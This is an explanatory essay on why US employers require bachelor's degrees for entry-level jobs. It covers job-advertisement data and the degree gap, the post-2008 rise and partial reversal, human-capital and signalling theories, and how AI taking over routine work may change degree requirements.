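# Degree requirements for entry-level jobs, whom they exclude, and what AI changes

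## How entry-level job advertisements came to ask for degrees

Employers in the United States often ask for a bachelor's degree for entry-level jobs, meaning jobs open to people with little or no work experience. A little over a third of American adults have one. Employers that require the degree exclude everyone else before looking at what they can do. Economists, employers and campaigners disagree about why employers require it. Some think the work needs what colleges teach. Some think employers use the degree to infer ability they cannot observe directly, and others think the requirement is a habit that employers could drop with little harm. AI is relevant to this dispute because it now does some of the work that employers used to give beginners, and because both applicants and employers use it in hiring.

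A degree is one kind of credential, meaning any record used as evidence of a person's ability, such as a licence, a certificate or a work history. Employers set other conditions too, notably experience requirements, which specify a number of years in work. In the Harvard Business School study *Dismissed by Degrees*, Fuller and Raman (2017) concentrated on the four-year degree because they believed it did most to restrict opportunity for workers with mid-level skills.

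### Requirement, preference and hire

A degree requirement is a statement in a job advertisement that applicants must hold a degree, here meaning a bachelor's degree. A degree preference is an employer's tendency to choose graduates, whether or not the advertisement asks for a degree. An employer can therefore delete the requirement from every advertisement and still hire only graduates. Many companies have announced skills-based hiring, the practice of choosing applicants by demonstrated ability rather than by degree. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) examines whether companies that dropped their degree requirements changed whom they hired. Employers still value degrees, according to *Employers still want the degree* (2026) by Lumina Foundation, which campaigns for more Americans to finish college.

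Advertisements can also understate what an employer demands. A garage may ask for a mechanic's certificate without mentioning the vocational training needed to earn it, and a hospital advertising for a surgeon need not mention medical school. A count of advertisements therefore measures the requirements employers write down, which differ from the qualifications of the people they hire.

### What job-posting data record and miss

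Almost all the figures on degree requirements come from online advertisements that firms collect in bulk. One of the main collectors was Burning Glass Technologies (2014), now part of Lightcast. Its programs visited more than 40,000 websites each day and copied the advertisements they found. Other software then sorted the text of each advertisement into some 70 fields, such as employer, job title, salary and education, and removed duplicates. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014) report in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data* that the company counted repeats of an advertisement within 60 days as duplicates, and that removing them eliminated more than half of the advertisements collected.

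Advertisements that mention a degree can be hard to classify. Carnevale and colleagues reproduce one for a logistics technician in Indiana that asked for a bachelor's degree, one to two years of related experience or training, or an equivalent mixture. Software that looks for the word "bachelor's" will record a degree requirement, though a person without a degree could apply. When an advertisement mentions several levels of education, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, records the lowest. By that measure, 17.8% of US advertisements on Indeed required a bachelor's degree or more in January 2024. The share that mentioned such a degree, as a requirement or a preference, was 22.4%.

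Many jobs are never advertised online. Carnevale and colleagues estimated in 2014 that employers posted 60 to 70% of openings online. The proportion was 80 to 90% for openings requiring a bachelor's degree, 40 to 60% for those requiring a high-school diploma, and only 30 to 40% for those requiring some college or a two-year degree. Coverage has probably improved since then. The Washington State Employment Security Department put it at 85% of labour demand for 2016, with small businesses and union hiring halls making up most of the remainder. But there are still far fewer advertisements than hires. Chmura, which sells such data, counted 34.0 million online advertisements in 2018 against 68.9 million hires. Some of the difference arises because an employer may fill several posts from one advertisement, and some because employers hire without advertising. Workshift, a news site on education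 and work, cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues in which workplaces that reported no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40% of the next month's hires. Firms also post some advertisements for jobs that don't exist, in order to collect résumés.

Online advertisements over-represent jobs for graduates, so they overstate the share of all openings that require a degree. Trends in that share are more reliable than its level, provided the bias stays about the same from year to year. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, checked the Burning Glass data against official surveys and found the mix of occupations and industries tilted towards skilled work but fairly stable over time. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that its advertisements tracked government measures of openings and hires, both in total and by sector.

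Most of the disagreement between published figures arises because researchers differ in how they treat advertisements that name no education level, so the figures can all be correct. In January 2024, 52% of US advertisements on Indeed named no level. Degree requirements appeared in 17.8% of all advertisements, or about 37% of those that named a level. Carnevale and colleagues, who also found no level in about half of their advertisements, filled the gaps with estimates based on the occupation and the state. After this adjustment, employers appeared to want a bachelor's degree or better in over half of all online advertisements.

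British job advertisements require degrees less often than American ones, but the gap is smaller among advertisements that mention education. In HRreview's *Only 14% of job postings mention education requirements*, Indeed's figures show that 14% of British advertisements mention education and about 5% require a degree. In the United States, nearly 50% mention education and, as noted above, a little under a fifth require a degree. In both countries, then, roughly a third of the advertisements that mention education require a degree. British employers may care less about degrees, or they may list fewer requirements. The advertisements alone don't show which is true, and this is one reason to be careful about applying American findings to other countries.

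### From the personnel office to the online form

Formal requirements in job advertisements depend on having someone whose job is to write them. American factories had few such people in the late nineteenth century, and line managers hired largely as they saw fit. Jacoby's *Employing Bureaucracy* describes how employment became less haphazard, more lasting and more career-oriented over the twentieth century, and how the new personnel managers repeatedly clashed with the line managers whose powers they took over. *War and Peace* (Baron, Dobbin and Jennings, 1986) studies the same growth of personnel administration across US industry. A foreman could judge a labourer by a day's work, but central personnel staff filling posts in departments they did not run presumably wanted something they could easily check on paper, such as a diploma.

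Between 1890 and 1940, universities placed their graduates in corporate jobs (Groeger, 2018). But graduates were still scarce in 1940, when only about one adult in twenty had completed four years of college, according to that year's census. An employer who insisted on a degree for clerks or supervisors would have had few applicants. College attendance grew greatly after the Second World War, and by the 1970s employers had many graduates to choose from. They also had a new legal reason to be wary of hiring tests after the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

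According to Fuller and Raman, automation and offshoring took away much routine work from the 1980s onward, and the remaining work involved dealing more with other people. Employers began to treat a degree as a proxy for social skills in middle-skill jobs, which require more than a high-school diploma but less than a bachelor's degree.

Job advertising moved online in the mid-1990s. Newspapers had charged for space, so employers kept their demands short. An extra line on a website cost nothing, and Carnevale and colleagues note that employers used the room to describe the job and the company in detail. Online job boards cut the cost of advertising by up to 80%, according to UK estimates that Indeed Hiring Lab quotes. Applying also became easier. Both changes probably encouraged employers to list more requirements, since adding one was free and they had more applications to get through. Online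 application systems also made each requirement stricter. A manager reading letters can overlook a missing degree when the rest of the letter is good, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has pointed out that many online systems reject the applicant automatically.

Researchers can't easily establish how far requirements rose before 2007, because the large collections of online advertisements they use begin around then. The evidence for the early 2000s is indirect. Burning Glass Technologies found that insurance claims clerks and production clerks in their forties were 60% as likely as those in their twenties to hold a bachelor's degree. That fits a gradual rise in what employers asked of new clerks, but younger Americans are also more likely to hold degrees in general, which would explain at least part of the gap.

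### The degree gap

Burning Glass Technologies and Fuller and Raman both used a measure now usually called the degree gap, which is the share of advertisements for an occupation that require a degree minus the share of its current workers who hold one. They took the first number from online advertisements and the second from census surveys. They included only occupations in which 25% to 75% of advertisements asked for a degree. Outside that range, employers largely agree on whether to ask for one. They did so in 96% of advertisements for mechanical engineers and 8% of those for stock clerks.

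Fuller and Raman analyzed 26 million job advertisements from 2015. In their best-known example, 67% of advertisements for production supervisors, who oversee workers on a factory floor, asked for a degree, while 16% of the people doing the job had one. Burning Glass Technologies had earlier found that 65% of advertisements for executive assistants asked for a degree, while 19% of executive assistants had one.

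| Occupation | Advertisements requiring a degree | Workers with a degree | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production supervisors | 67% | 16% | 51 | Fuller and Raman |
| Executive assistants | 65% | 19% | 46 | Burning Glass Technologies |
| Insurance claims clerks | 49% | 25% | 24 | Burning Glass Technologies |
| Construction supervisors | 33% | 12% | 21 | Burning Glass Technologies |
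| Production clerks | 48% | 32% | 16 | Burning Glass Technologies |
| Nurses and other health practitioners | 33% | 33% | 0 | Burning Glass Technologies |

Burning Glass Technologies attributed the missing gap in many health jobs to licences and certificates, which give employers another way to check competence.

Fuller and Raman multiplied each gap by the number of people in the occupation to estimate how many jobs were "at risk of degree inflation". For production supervisors, 51% of 603,000 workers gives about 308,000. The total for all the occupations they examined is 6.2 million. This is a projection of what would happen if the workforce came to match the advertisements, not a count of people whom employers have turned away.

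The gap has a weakness that affects every finding based on it. It compares one year's advertisements with a workforce hired over several decades, and the older workers started when fewer people went to college. Among production clerks aged 21 to 30, 48% held a degree and 48% of advertisements required one, so the whole 16-point gap came from older clerks. A wide gap also does not mean that requirements are rising. For supervisors of office staff, employers asked for a degree in 71% of advertisements in 2010 and 70% in 2015, while the share of these supervisors with a degree rose from 31% to 34%, so the gap narrowed from 40 points to 36.

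The gap shows that employers ask newcomers for more education than many of their established workers have. They may or may not need to, and the literature uses two terms to make that distinction. Degree inflation is a rise in degree requirements for a job whose work has not changed enough to need them. Upskilling is a rise in the education, experience or skills that employers ask for within the same occupation, whatever the cause. Degree inflation is therefore one kind of upskilling. If a drafting job now involves engineering software and purchasing decisions, a rise in its requirements may be upskilling without degree inflation.

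### The rise after 2008 and the partial reversal

The sharpest recorded rise came with the recession that began at the end of 2007. The share of advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree went up by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, on an estimate from 68 million advertisements that Fuller and Raman cite. Since the whole country was changing at once, a national figure cannot show how much of this the recession caused. Economists approach such problems with difference-in-differences, a method that estimates an effect by comparing how an affected group and an unaffected group change over the same period. Take two invented cities and the share of advertisements in each that require a degree:

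- Hard-hit city: 30% before the recession, 40% after, a rise of 10 points.
- Spared city: 25% before the recession, 29% after, a rise of 4 points.

The estimated effect is 10 − 4 = 6 points. This assumes that, without the recession, requirements would have risen as much in the hard-hit city as in the spared one. If they were already rising faster in the hard-hit city before the recession, some of the 6 points comes from that earlier trend. Hershbein and Kahn made a similar comparison across American metropolitan areas, using 87 million advertisements, and found education and experience requirements about 5 percentage points more common where the recession had hit hard. Their data include no advertisements from 2008 or 2009, so they could compare requirements before and after those years but not track the rise during them.

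Degree requirements then eased slowly but stayed above their earlier level. From about 2017 the decline was visible within occupations. Burning Glass Institute's *The Emerging Degree Reset* (2022), which analyses over 51 million advertisements, reports that requirements fell materially between 2017 and 2019 in 46% of middle-skill occupations and 31% of high-skill ones. The share of advertisements asking for a degree fell from 62% to 41% for insurance sales agents, and then to 36% in 2020, but only from 92% to 91% for IT project managers. During the pandemic, employers relaxed requirements further in occupations short of staff. They asked for a degree in 35% of advertisements for intensive-care nurses in 2019 and 23% in 2020. The Conference Board's *Employers Lowering Education Qualifications* (2021) also reports a decline in occupations that do not usually need a degree, even though unemployment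 had jumped, whereas after 2008 requirements had risen along with unemployment.

The Institute called the declines that began before the pandemic "structural" and expected many of them to last. That was a strong conclusion to draw from two years of data, especially when employers were finding it steadily harder to recruit. An employer may drop a degree requirement because it has reconsidered the need for one or because it is short of applicants, and the advertisement changes in the same way in both cases.

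The share of US job advertisements on Indeed requiring at least a bachelor's degree fell from 20.4% in January 2019 to 17.8% in January 2024, after adjustment for changes in the mix of jobs, with declines in 41 of 47 sectors. Without that adjustment, a boom in software hiring would raise the share even if no employer changed its requirements. The mix of jobs has a large effect in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, where over half of advertisements require a degree, but just under 20% would if the city had the national mix of job titles.

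The decline has since stopped. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that the adjusted share had been edging up since March 2024, and treats this as a genuine increase in requirements within the same kinds of job. Averaged over twelve months, the adjusted share rose from 18.5% at its low point to 18.6%. Although a twelve-month average is slow to reflect recent changes, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point is better described as a levelling-off. The unadjusted share rose from 16.6% in November 2023 to 19.3% in November 2025, but most of that increase does not appear in the adjusted series. The 19.3% figure is also not comparable with the earlier 17.8%, which is adjusted.

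These series cover advertisements at every level of seniority, which limits what they can show about beginners. In 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab classed 46% of its US advertisements as entry-level and about 14% as senior, and the number of entry-level advertisements has been falling since 2022. If employers ask for degrees more often when they fill senior posts, that shift would raise the overall share of advertisements asking for degrees even if requirements for beginners stayed the same. In Canada, official vacancy statistics still showed employers moving away from degree requirements, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Job vacancies requiring degree are shrinking* (2026).

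### Different fields, different directions

Degree requirements have fallen in some fields and risen in others, which the national average does not show. In *Are Bachelor's Degrees Losing Their Importance in Recruiting?*, the Business–Higher Education Forum, an American association of companies and universities, reports that the share of advertisements for production managers that require a degree fell from 39% in 2010 to 28% in 2025. For machine operators and technicians, the share fell from 6% to 2%. It stayed at about 11% in clerical work and construction, and kept rising in IT, finance and engineering. Hatton and Milde's *Degree Requirements are Dropping* uses Lightcast's data and covers only jobs that have typically required a degree. Requirements in those jobs have fallen by roughly 14% since 2019 overall and by 24% in transportation, but have risen by about 19% in law, compliance and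 public safety. IT and computer science had the second-largest increase of any field.

The levels are again not comparable. BHEF's figure for clerical work is 11%, while the 2014 Burning Glass study's figure for office and administrative jobs is 45%. That difference is far too large to be a change in employers' behaviour, since BHEF itself found no trend.

For the graduate professions, sources disagree even on whether degree requirements have risen or fallen. Indeed's adjusted figures show requirements in software development falling by 8.4 points between January 2019 and January 2024, and the Burning Glass Institute counted finance and engineering among the fields with the most pronounced declines between 2017 and 2019. Different periods may explain part of the conflict with BHEF, whose comparison starts in 2010. They explain less of the conflict over IT, where Hatton and Milde describe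 a fairly consistent increase since 2019. Differences in how the studies classify advertisements could matter more. If a software company changes "bachelor's degree required" to "associate's degree required, bachelor's preferred", Indeed's method records that the bachelor's requirement was dropped, while a method that counts any mention of a bachelor's degree records no change.

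## The view that employers ask for degrees because the work needs them

An employer may ask for a degree because the job needs what graduates know. Economists who take this view argue that education adds to human capital, the knowledge and skill that people gain through education or practice and that make them more productive. They also argue that the tasks in many occupations have become harder, that a firm with competitors would not keep paying graduates extra without getting more in return, and that people who learn quickly cost less to train.

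### Why a firm would leave training to colleges

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, began with a firm that hires in a competitive market and gives no training. Such a firm pays a worker what the worker adds to its revenue. Training complicates this, because the firm spends money now on output that it will receive later. Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful only to the firm that gives it, from general training, which is useful to many firms. Once a worker has general training, other firms will offer pay that matches the worker's new productivity, and the firm that did the training gets nothing back. It will therefore provide general training only if trainees bear the cost themselves, by accepting lower pay:

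W = MP − C

Here W is the trainee's wage, MP is what the trainee could produce by working the whole time, and C is the cost of training, including the output lost while the trainee is learning. Suppose a trainee could produce $50,000 a year, loses $10,000 of that to time spent learning, and needs $5,000 of instruction. Then C is $15,000 and W is $35,000.

The same equation describes a student, whose costs are tuition and the earnings given up by studying. Becker regarded schools and firms as substitutes for many kinds of training. Lawyers had once apprenticed in law firms and engineers had learned on the job, but both now went to professional schools. Becker thought firms usually taught a new industrial skill first because they were the first to notice its value, and schools took over some of the teaching as demand grew. A new degree requirement may therefore mean that training has moved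 from the firm to the college.

Philip Levine, an economist at Wellesley College, gives a modern example in an interview for *An Evolving Role for College* (Deshpande, 2021). An employer will teach staff to use its own software but not Python, a common programming language, because they could take that skill to another firm. This explains why an employer would want applicants who already know Python, but not why they should need a diploma, since people can learn Python without going to college. Defenders of the human-capital view have to add that colleges teach a mix of skills that is hard to acquire elsewhere. Ben Wildavsky, a higher education writer at the University of Virginia, told Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, that graduates earn more because they develop broad and targeted skills that help them throughout a career.

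### Harder work under the same job title

*After Everything* (Carnevale, Smith and colleagues, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, provides the best-known figures on rising demand for education beyond high school. It attributes about 70% of the increase over recent decades to occupations that had not needed such education before, and the remaining 30% to new occupations and the growth of those that already needed it. Its example is the factory foreman of the 1960s, many of whose functions now belong to manufacturing engineers. But if engineers have taken over the technical part of the foreman's job, it isn't obvious that the supervisor who remains needs more education than before, so this change may not explain why so many advertisements for production supervisors ask for a degree.

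Carnevale and colleagues project that 42% of US jobs (about 71 million of 171 million) will require at least a bachelor's degree by 2031. By their count, the share was 19% in 1983 and 36% in 2021. They say their past projections came within 4% of the actual totals.

The historical figures on how many jobs "require" a degree rest largely on household surveys, which record how much education workers have. If a graduate takes a job that a non-graduate used to do, the share of jobs that "require" a degree can rise even though the work is the same. A projection can extend that trend accurately without showing that employers need the graduates. Carnevale and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are higher than the official ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but argue that the official data miss certificates and count too many low-skill jobs. Missing certificates could make the official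 figure too low for education after high school in general, but not for bachelor's degrees. Lumina Foundation, which campaigns for college, helped pay for their research.

Evidence about the tasks themselves avoids this problem. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, the Harvard economist David Deming (2021) documents a long shift from routine work to open-ended decision-making. The share of US jobs that require such decisions rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018, and nearly half of the increase came after 2007, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Increasing Earnings of Workers Who Can Make Good Decisions* (2021).

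Work has also become more social. Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), found that jobs requiring much social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs involving much mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming explains this with a model in which colleagues trade tasks so that each can do more of what they do best. Trading takes time and causes misunderstandings, and social skills reduce both. These skills are most valuable in jobs with varied and unpredictable tasks, where there is more to gain from dividing up the work.

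Graduates have received most of the benefit. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) compared American men aged 23 to 33 in two generations, one working mostly in the 1980s and 1990s and the other in the 2000s and early 2010s. It measured the extra pay that went with a score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average person and someone ahead of five-sixths of the population.

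| Skill | Extra pay, older generation | Extra pay, younger generation |
|---|---|---|
| Social skills | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Cognitive test scores | 15.4% | 8.6% |

The growth in the reward for social skills went mainly to college-educated men, which fits the human-capital view. The fall in the reward for test scores counts against at least the version of that view in which employers want graduates only for their analytical ability. Kim and Kwon measured social skill by asking people how outgoing they were, and one of the questions for the older generation was about how sociable they had been at age six, which college could not have affected.

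### What employers pay for

If non-graduates could do the same work, a firm could hire them for less and undercut rivals that paid more for graduates. The extra pay that graduates receive, known as the college wage premium, would then shrink. This argument is weaker for public employers, which competitors can't put out of business. In an entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Becker put the premium over high-school graduates at about 45% until the early 1960s and more than 75% in 1997. When the premium dipped in the 1970s, some economists began to wonder whether degrees were only "credentials". Becker noted that such talk stopped once the premium recovered.

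The recovery shows that employers' demand for graduates rose relative to the number available. It doesn't show that college produced the ability employers were paying for, because they would also pay for ability that college had not produced. Wages also haven't kept rising for all graduates. Deshpande cites an analysis in which wages for the bottom 60% of college graduates fell by 2.4% between 2000 and 2018.

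The premium is relevant to entry-level requirements because it doesn't come entirely from graduates who became surgeons and lawyers. The New York Times reported in 2011, using Georgetown's figures, that graduates earned more than non-graduates even as cashiers, plumbers and secretaries. Deming (2023), in *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?*, used a survey that followed Americans up to age 60, and found that the premium grew from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55. About half of that growth remained when Deming compared people in the same occupation who had been in their jobs equally long. If firms pay for productivity, graduates in those occupations must be getting more productive relative to their colleagues. Still, one occupational title covers many different jobs, and graduate secretaries may be more likely to work for chief executives.

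Deming attributes the growing premium to differences in how fast people learn. Fast learners stay in education longer and then enter complex jobs, where there is more to learn. In less routine occupations, wages were more than 20% higher after 15 years in the job, while in routine ones they hardly grew after the fourth year. An employer filling a complex job has good reason to want a fast learner, who will cost less to train and keep improving. The employer may also have later promotion in mind. Nicole Smith, Georgetown's chief economist, told Higher Ed Dive that state governments which had dropped the degree requirement for entry-level jobs still required a degree for promotion.

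In Deming's model, however, people who start with more ability to learn get more education. An employer could therefore prefer graduates even if college had taught them nothing, because the degree would signal an ability that graduates had before they enrolled. This is a different theory of why employers ask for degrees.

### Students just above and just below the line

The main objection to using the wage premium as evidence is that people who go to college differ from those who don't. They tend to have better school results and richer parents, and many would have earned more anyway. Becker answered that the premium remains after adjusting for IQ and family background. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and they rarely measure ambition or persistence well.

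Admission cut-offs allow a better comparison. Suppose a university admits most applicants who score 1,000 on the SAT, an American admissions test, and rejects most of those who score 990. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, and a little luck could have put any of them on the other side. If later earnings jump at the cut-off but school records and family backgrounds do not, admission probably caused the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

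Mountjoy (2025), in *Marginal Returns to Public Universities*, identified hundreds of such cut-offs in the records of all 35 public universities in Texas. Scoring just above a cut-off raised an applicant's chance of admission by 27 percentage points and the chance of enrolling at that university by 15 points. Because the cut-off changed the path of only 15 applicants in every 100, the difference in average earnings across it understates the effect on those 15. Mountjoy corrected for this by dividing:

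effect of enrolling = jump in average earnings ÷ jump in the share who enrol

The average jump of about $500 for everyone near the cut-off, divided by 0.15, gives roughly $3,300 for each student whom the cut-off moved into the university, which is the size of the gain Mountjoy estimated.

These students earned less than the rejected ones at first, because more of them were still studying. Their earnings caught up about six years after they applied, and from the eighth year they earned about 8% more. They also completed an extra year's worth of study at four-year colleges. Ten years after applying, about 53% of them held a bachelor's degree, compared with 41% of the rejected students, according to NBER's *New Evidence on the Returns to Attending College*.

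The objection is about half right in this case. The admitted students attended universities whose students earned on average $6,700 more than students at the colleges they would otherwise have attended, but the admitted students themselves gained only $3,300. Comparing average student earnings across colleges therefore made the benefit look about twice as large as it was.

The 8% mostly compares admission with other higher education, since only 6% of the students would have had none if rejected. Half would have gone to another four-year university. Mountjoy found larger effects among students who would not have attended a four-year college if rejected. This may help to explain why Seth Zimmerman found a gain of 22% in Florida, where the cut-off decided whether many students went to university at all (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal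 Students*, 2022). The two studies disagree about poorer students, who gained most in Florida and least in Texas.

College does seem to raise earnings, then, even for students who only just get in. But admission gave these students both an education and a better chance of a diploma to show employers, and comparing students on either side of the cut-off can't show how much each contributed. Also, if employers reserve good jobs for graduates, admission to college will raise a student's earnings whether or not those jobs need a degree. Some of the measured gain may therefore result from degree requirements, and that part can't justify them.

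### If AI takes the routine work

The human-capital view extends to AI. Machines have tended to take over routine tasks and leave people with the decisions, and in *Automation puts a premium on decision-making jobs* (2021), Axios expected AI to continue the pattern, "at least for now". A junior analyst, for example, might spend most of the week collecting figures and drafting reports. If AI does both, the analyst is left to judge whether the figures make sense and to explain them to a client. If colleges teach judgement and communication, the employer then has more reason to ask for a degree.

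Carnevale and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They expect automation to replace less-educated workers first, because graduates' skills adapt more easily to change, and they expect the fastest job growth where employers rely on education beyond high school. *The Future of Good Jobs*, a later report from the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, projects that 66% of good jobs in 2031 will go to people with at least a bachelor's degree and 15% to those with only a high-school education.

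Becker's wage equation suggests another way to reach the same result, although Becker was not writing about AI. Trainees pay for their training out of what they produce. Suppose AI did most of the routine work of the trainee in the earlier example, so that the trainee could add only $15,000 a year even with no time spent learning. Learning would still use up a fifth of that, or $3,000, and instruction would still cost $5,000, so the wage would have to fall from $35,000 to $7,000. Few people could live on that, so the firm would do better to hire people who had already trained elsewhere at their own expense.

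If this view is right, degree requirements should rise most in occupations where AI takes over the most routine work, including clerical jobs that seldom require a degree now. The graduate wage premium in those occupations should also rise, since employers would be paying for something they needed. If employers ask for more degrees without paying more for them, or drop the requirement as soon as they have trouble recruiting, the work probably didn't need graduates.

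All this assumes that AI takes over mainly the routine part of a job. Carnevale and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI was already moving into higher-level tasks, and that engineering and software development would probably be among the more affected fields. AI has since gone much further into both. Carnevale and colleagues also put musicians and artists among the workers least at risk, which now looks wrong. If AI can do analysis as well as routine work, a degree that was valuable for teaching analysis becomes less valuable.

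Judgement may also come more from experience than from college. According to NBER's summary of Deming's research, experienced workers make fewer errors because they have more past cases to draw on. American earnings peaked between the ages of 35 and 39 in 1960, but between 55 and 59 in 2017, when far more jobs involved decisions. An employer whose junior staff mostly make decisions might therefore ask for several years of experience, with or without a degree.

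## The view that a degree is a signal of ability

A degree can reveal ability that graduates had before they enrolled, if able people find college easier than others do and employers can't see ability directly. Able people can then set themselves apart by finishing college, and employers can pick them out by requiring a degree. In this case, economists call earning a degree a signal, which is an action that reveals an applicant's ability because less able people find it harder.

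### How a useless education can raise pay

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer doesn't know beforehand how productive an applicant will be and may take a while to find out. He distinguished traits that applicants can't change, such as age, from those they can change by spending money, time and mental effort, such as education.

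In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, and education changes neither figure. Reaching education level y costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2. The employer believes that everyone with at least a certain level, y*, produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays them accordingly. Nobody gains by going beyond y* or by stopping partway, so each person chooses between y* and no education at all:

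- The less able stay out if 2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1.
- The more able enrol if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At a level of 1.5 the choices look like this:

| Group | Pay without education | Pay with education | Cost of education | Pay minus cost, if educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More able | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

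Only the more able are better off getting an education, so the employer finds that educated recruits produce 2 and the others produce 1, which confirms the employer's original belief. To an outsider, the required level of education looks like an ordinary entrance requirement and education seems to raise productivity, although the recruits would have produced just as much without it.

For a more able worker, the education costs 0.75 and raises pay by 1, which is a good private return. The social return is negative, because the education uses up 0.75 without raising total output. If the groups are equally large, an employer that ignored education would pay everyone the average output of 1.5, and both groups would be better off than in the table. But no worker can bring this about alone, because a more able worker who skipped college would be paid only 1. Signalling can benefit more able workers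 if they are rare. If they made up a fifth of the workforce, everyone's pay without signalling would be the average output of 1.2, which is less than the 1.25 that more able workers keep by signalling.

Spence accepted that sorting people could be worth something if it put them in the right jobs. But in his example, requiring an education level of 1.9 sorts people no better than requiring 1.1, and it costs more. Nothing in the example pushes the requirement down, because any level between 1 and 2 confirms the employer's belief. Spence pointed out that equally able men and women could face different requirements, say 1.1 and 1.9, and that the difference could last because employers would judge each group on its own record.

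Some requirements in the model don't sort anyone. Suppose the less able and more able groups are equally large, and the employer pays 1.5 to people who have reached an education level of 0.4 and 1 to everyone else. The less able keep 1.1 if they get the education and the more able keep 1.3, so everybody gets it. The requirement is stable even though it doesn't show the employer who is more able. Spence also noted that employers' beliefs can drive a group out of a market, and the employers then get no evidence that might change their minds. An employer that rejects everyone without a degree is in that position, because it never finds out how they would have performed.

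### Filters, tests and who moves first

Kenneth Arrow's "Higher Education as a Filter", also from 1973, gave colleges a more active part in the sorting, filtering people once when they choose whom to admit and again when they decide who graduates. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, reproduces long extracts in *What Arrow Said About Education in 1973* on Bet On It. Arrow described the pure filter as a deliberately one-sided model. He thought that professional schools and undergraduate science courses plainly taught useful skills, but that the case was much less clear for most of the liberal arts. He also did not treat every benefit other than book learning as filtering. If college teaches students to be punctual and get along with others, it makes them more productive, which fits the human-capital view.

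Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, found a gap in Arrow's model. Arrow assumed that a student's school record equals the chance of graduating. Burdett took three groups of school-leavers, with records of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and average productivity equal to their group's record, and let the college admit the upper two groups. Entrants have an average productivity of 0.55 and graduates about 0.555. The graduates' average is higher only because students with records of 0.6 are more likely to finish. A graduate with a record of 0.6 is no more productive, on average, than someone with the same record who never enrolled. Employers could therefore use school records to hire straight from high school. The college adds information only if its exams reveal something that the school record did not.

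American employers have had trouble getting school records. *Information Externalities and the Social Payoff to Academic Achievement* (Bishop, 1987) cites a survey in which only 14% of small and medium-sized firms obtained a transcript before hiring a high-school graduate. In 1982, Nationwide Insurance had more than 1,200 applicants sign requests for their transcripts, and schools answered 93 of them. A college that only read school records and admitted the better students could still save employers work, as Burdett allowed, but it would be an expensive way to pass on a transcript.

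Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, asked why applicants pay for this information when employers use it. The answer resembles Becker's account of general training. A firm that paid to discover its best workers would have to raise their wages as soon as rivals learned who they were, so it could not recover the cost. The workers keep the higher wage, so they are willing to pay to be identified. Colleges are well placed to sell them this service because teachers learn a lot about their students while teaching, and the judgement of many teachers is worth more than that of one employer.

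In Stiglitz's basic example, as in Spence's, sorting only moves money from one group to another. But Stiglitz also showed that a market can have too little of it. Take some invented numbers:

- Half the workers would produce 2.8 in a skilled job and 1 in an unskilled job.
- The other half would produce nothing in a skilled job and 2 in an unskilled job.
- A test that tells them apart costs 1.5.

Without the test, employers put everyone in unskilled work, where average output and pay are 1.5. A worker suited to skilled work who took the test would earn 2.8 but keep only 1.3 after the test's cost of 1.5. That is less than workers earn without the test, so nobody takes it. If all the workers suited to skilled work took it, the others would earn 2 and the average worker would have 1.65, more than the 1.5 without the test. So whether degree requirements waste resources depends partly on how much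 damage a bad match does, which differs greatly between a receptionist and a structural engineer.

Economists use "signalling" and "screening" for two ways of dealing with a situation where one side knows less than the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described signalling as a costly step that informed people take to convince the uninformed, in its explanation of that year's Nobel prize in economics, shared by Spence, Stiglitz and George Akerlof. In screening, the uninformed offer a choice of terms, and people sort themselves by what they choose. Stiglitz and Weiss, in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, distinguish the two by who moves first. A student signals by earning a degree and then waiting for offers, while an employer screens by setting a test, or by advertising a salary for graduates and waiting to see who applies. A degree requirement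 usually involves both, because students choose college knowing what employers ask for, and employers rely on a signal that students acquired years earlier.

Another objection to the theory is that if only able people enrol, employers can identify them on the first day of term and needn't wait four years. Andrew Weiss raised this in 1983, and Noldeke and van Damme (1990) set it out. Competing employers would offer the high wage to anyone who had just enrolled, so less able people would enrol too and the signal would fail. In practice, employers do recruit students before they graduate, but they commonly make the offer conditional on the degree. That makes sense if finishing reveals something that enrolling does not, such as persistence.

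### The jump in pay at graduation

If employers pay for what college teaches, the last year should raise earnings by about as much as the year before. If they pay for the signal, earnings should jump when a student gets the diploma. Economists call this jump the sheepskin effect because universities once wrote diplomas on sheepskin.

Wood's *The Sheepskin Effect* reviews the American estimates, several of which are large. Jaeger and Page (1996) used a national survey that had begun to record diplomas as well as years of study. They found that among similar people with 16 years of education, those with a bachelor's degree earned 33% more than those with no degree. Park (1999) put the gain at 21% for a bachelor's degree, 11% for a two-year degree and 9% for a high-school diploma. But Kane and Rouse (1995), who had college transcripts, test scores and details of family background, found only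 small effects. The contrast suggests that at least some of the gain reflects differences between people that simpler surveys don't record.

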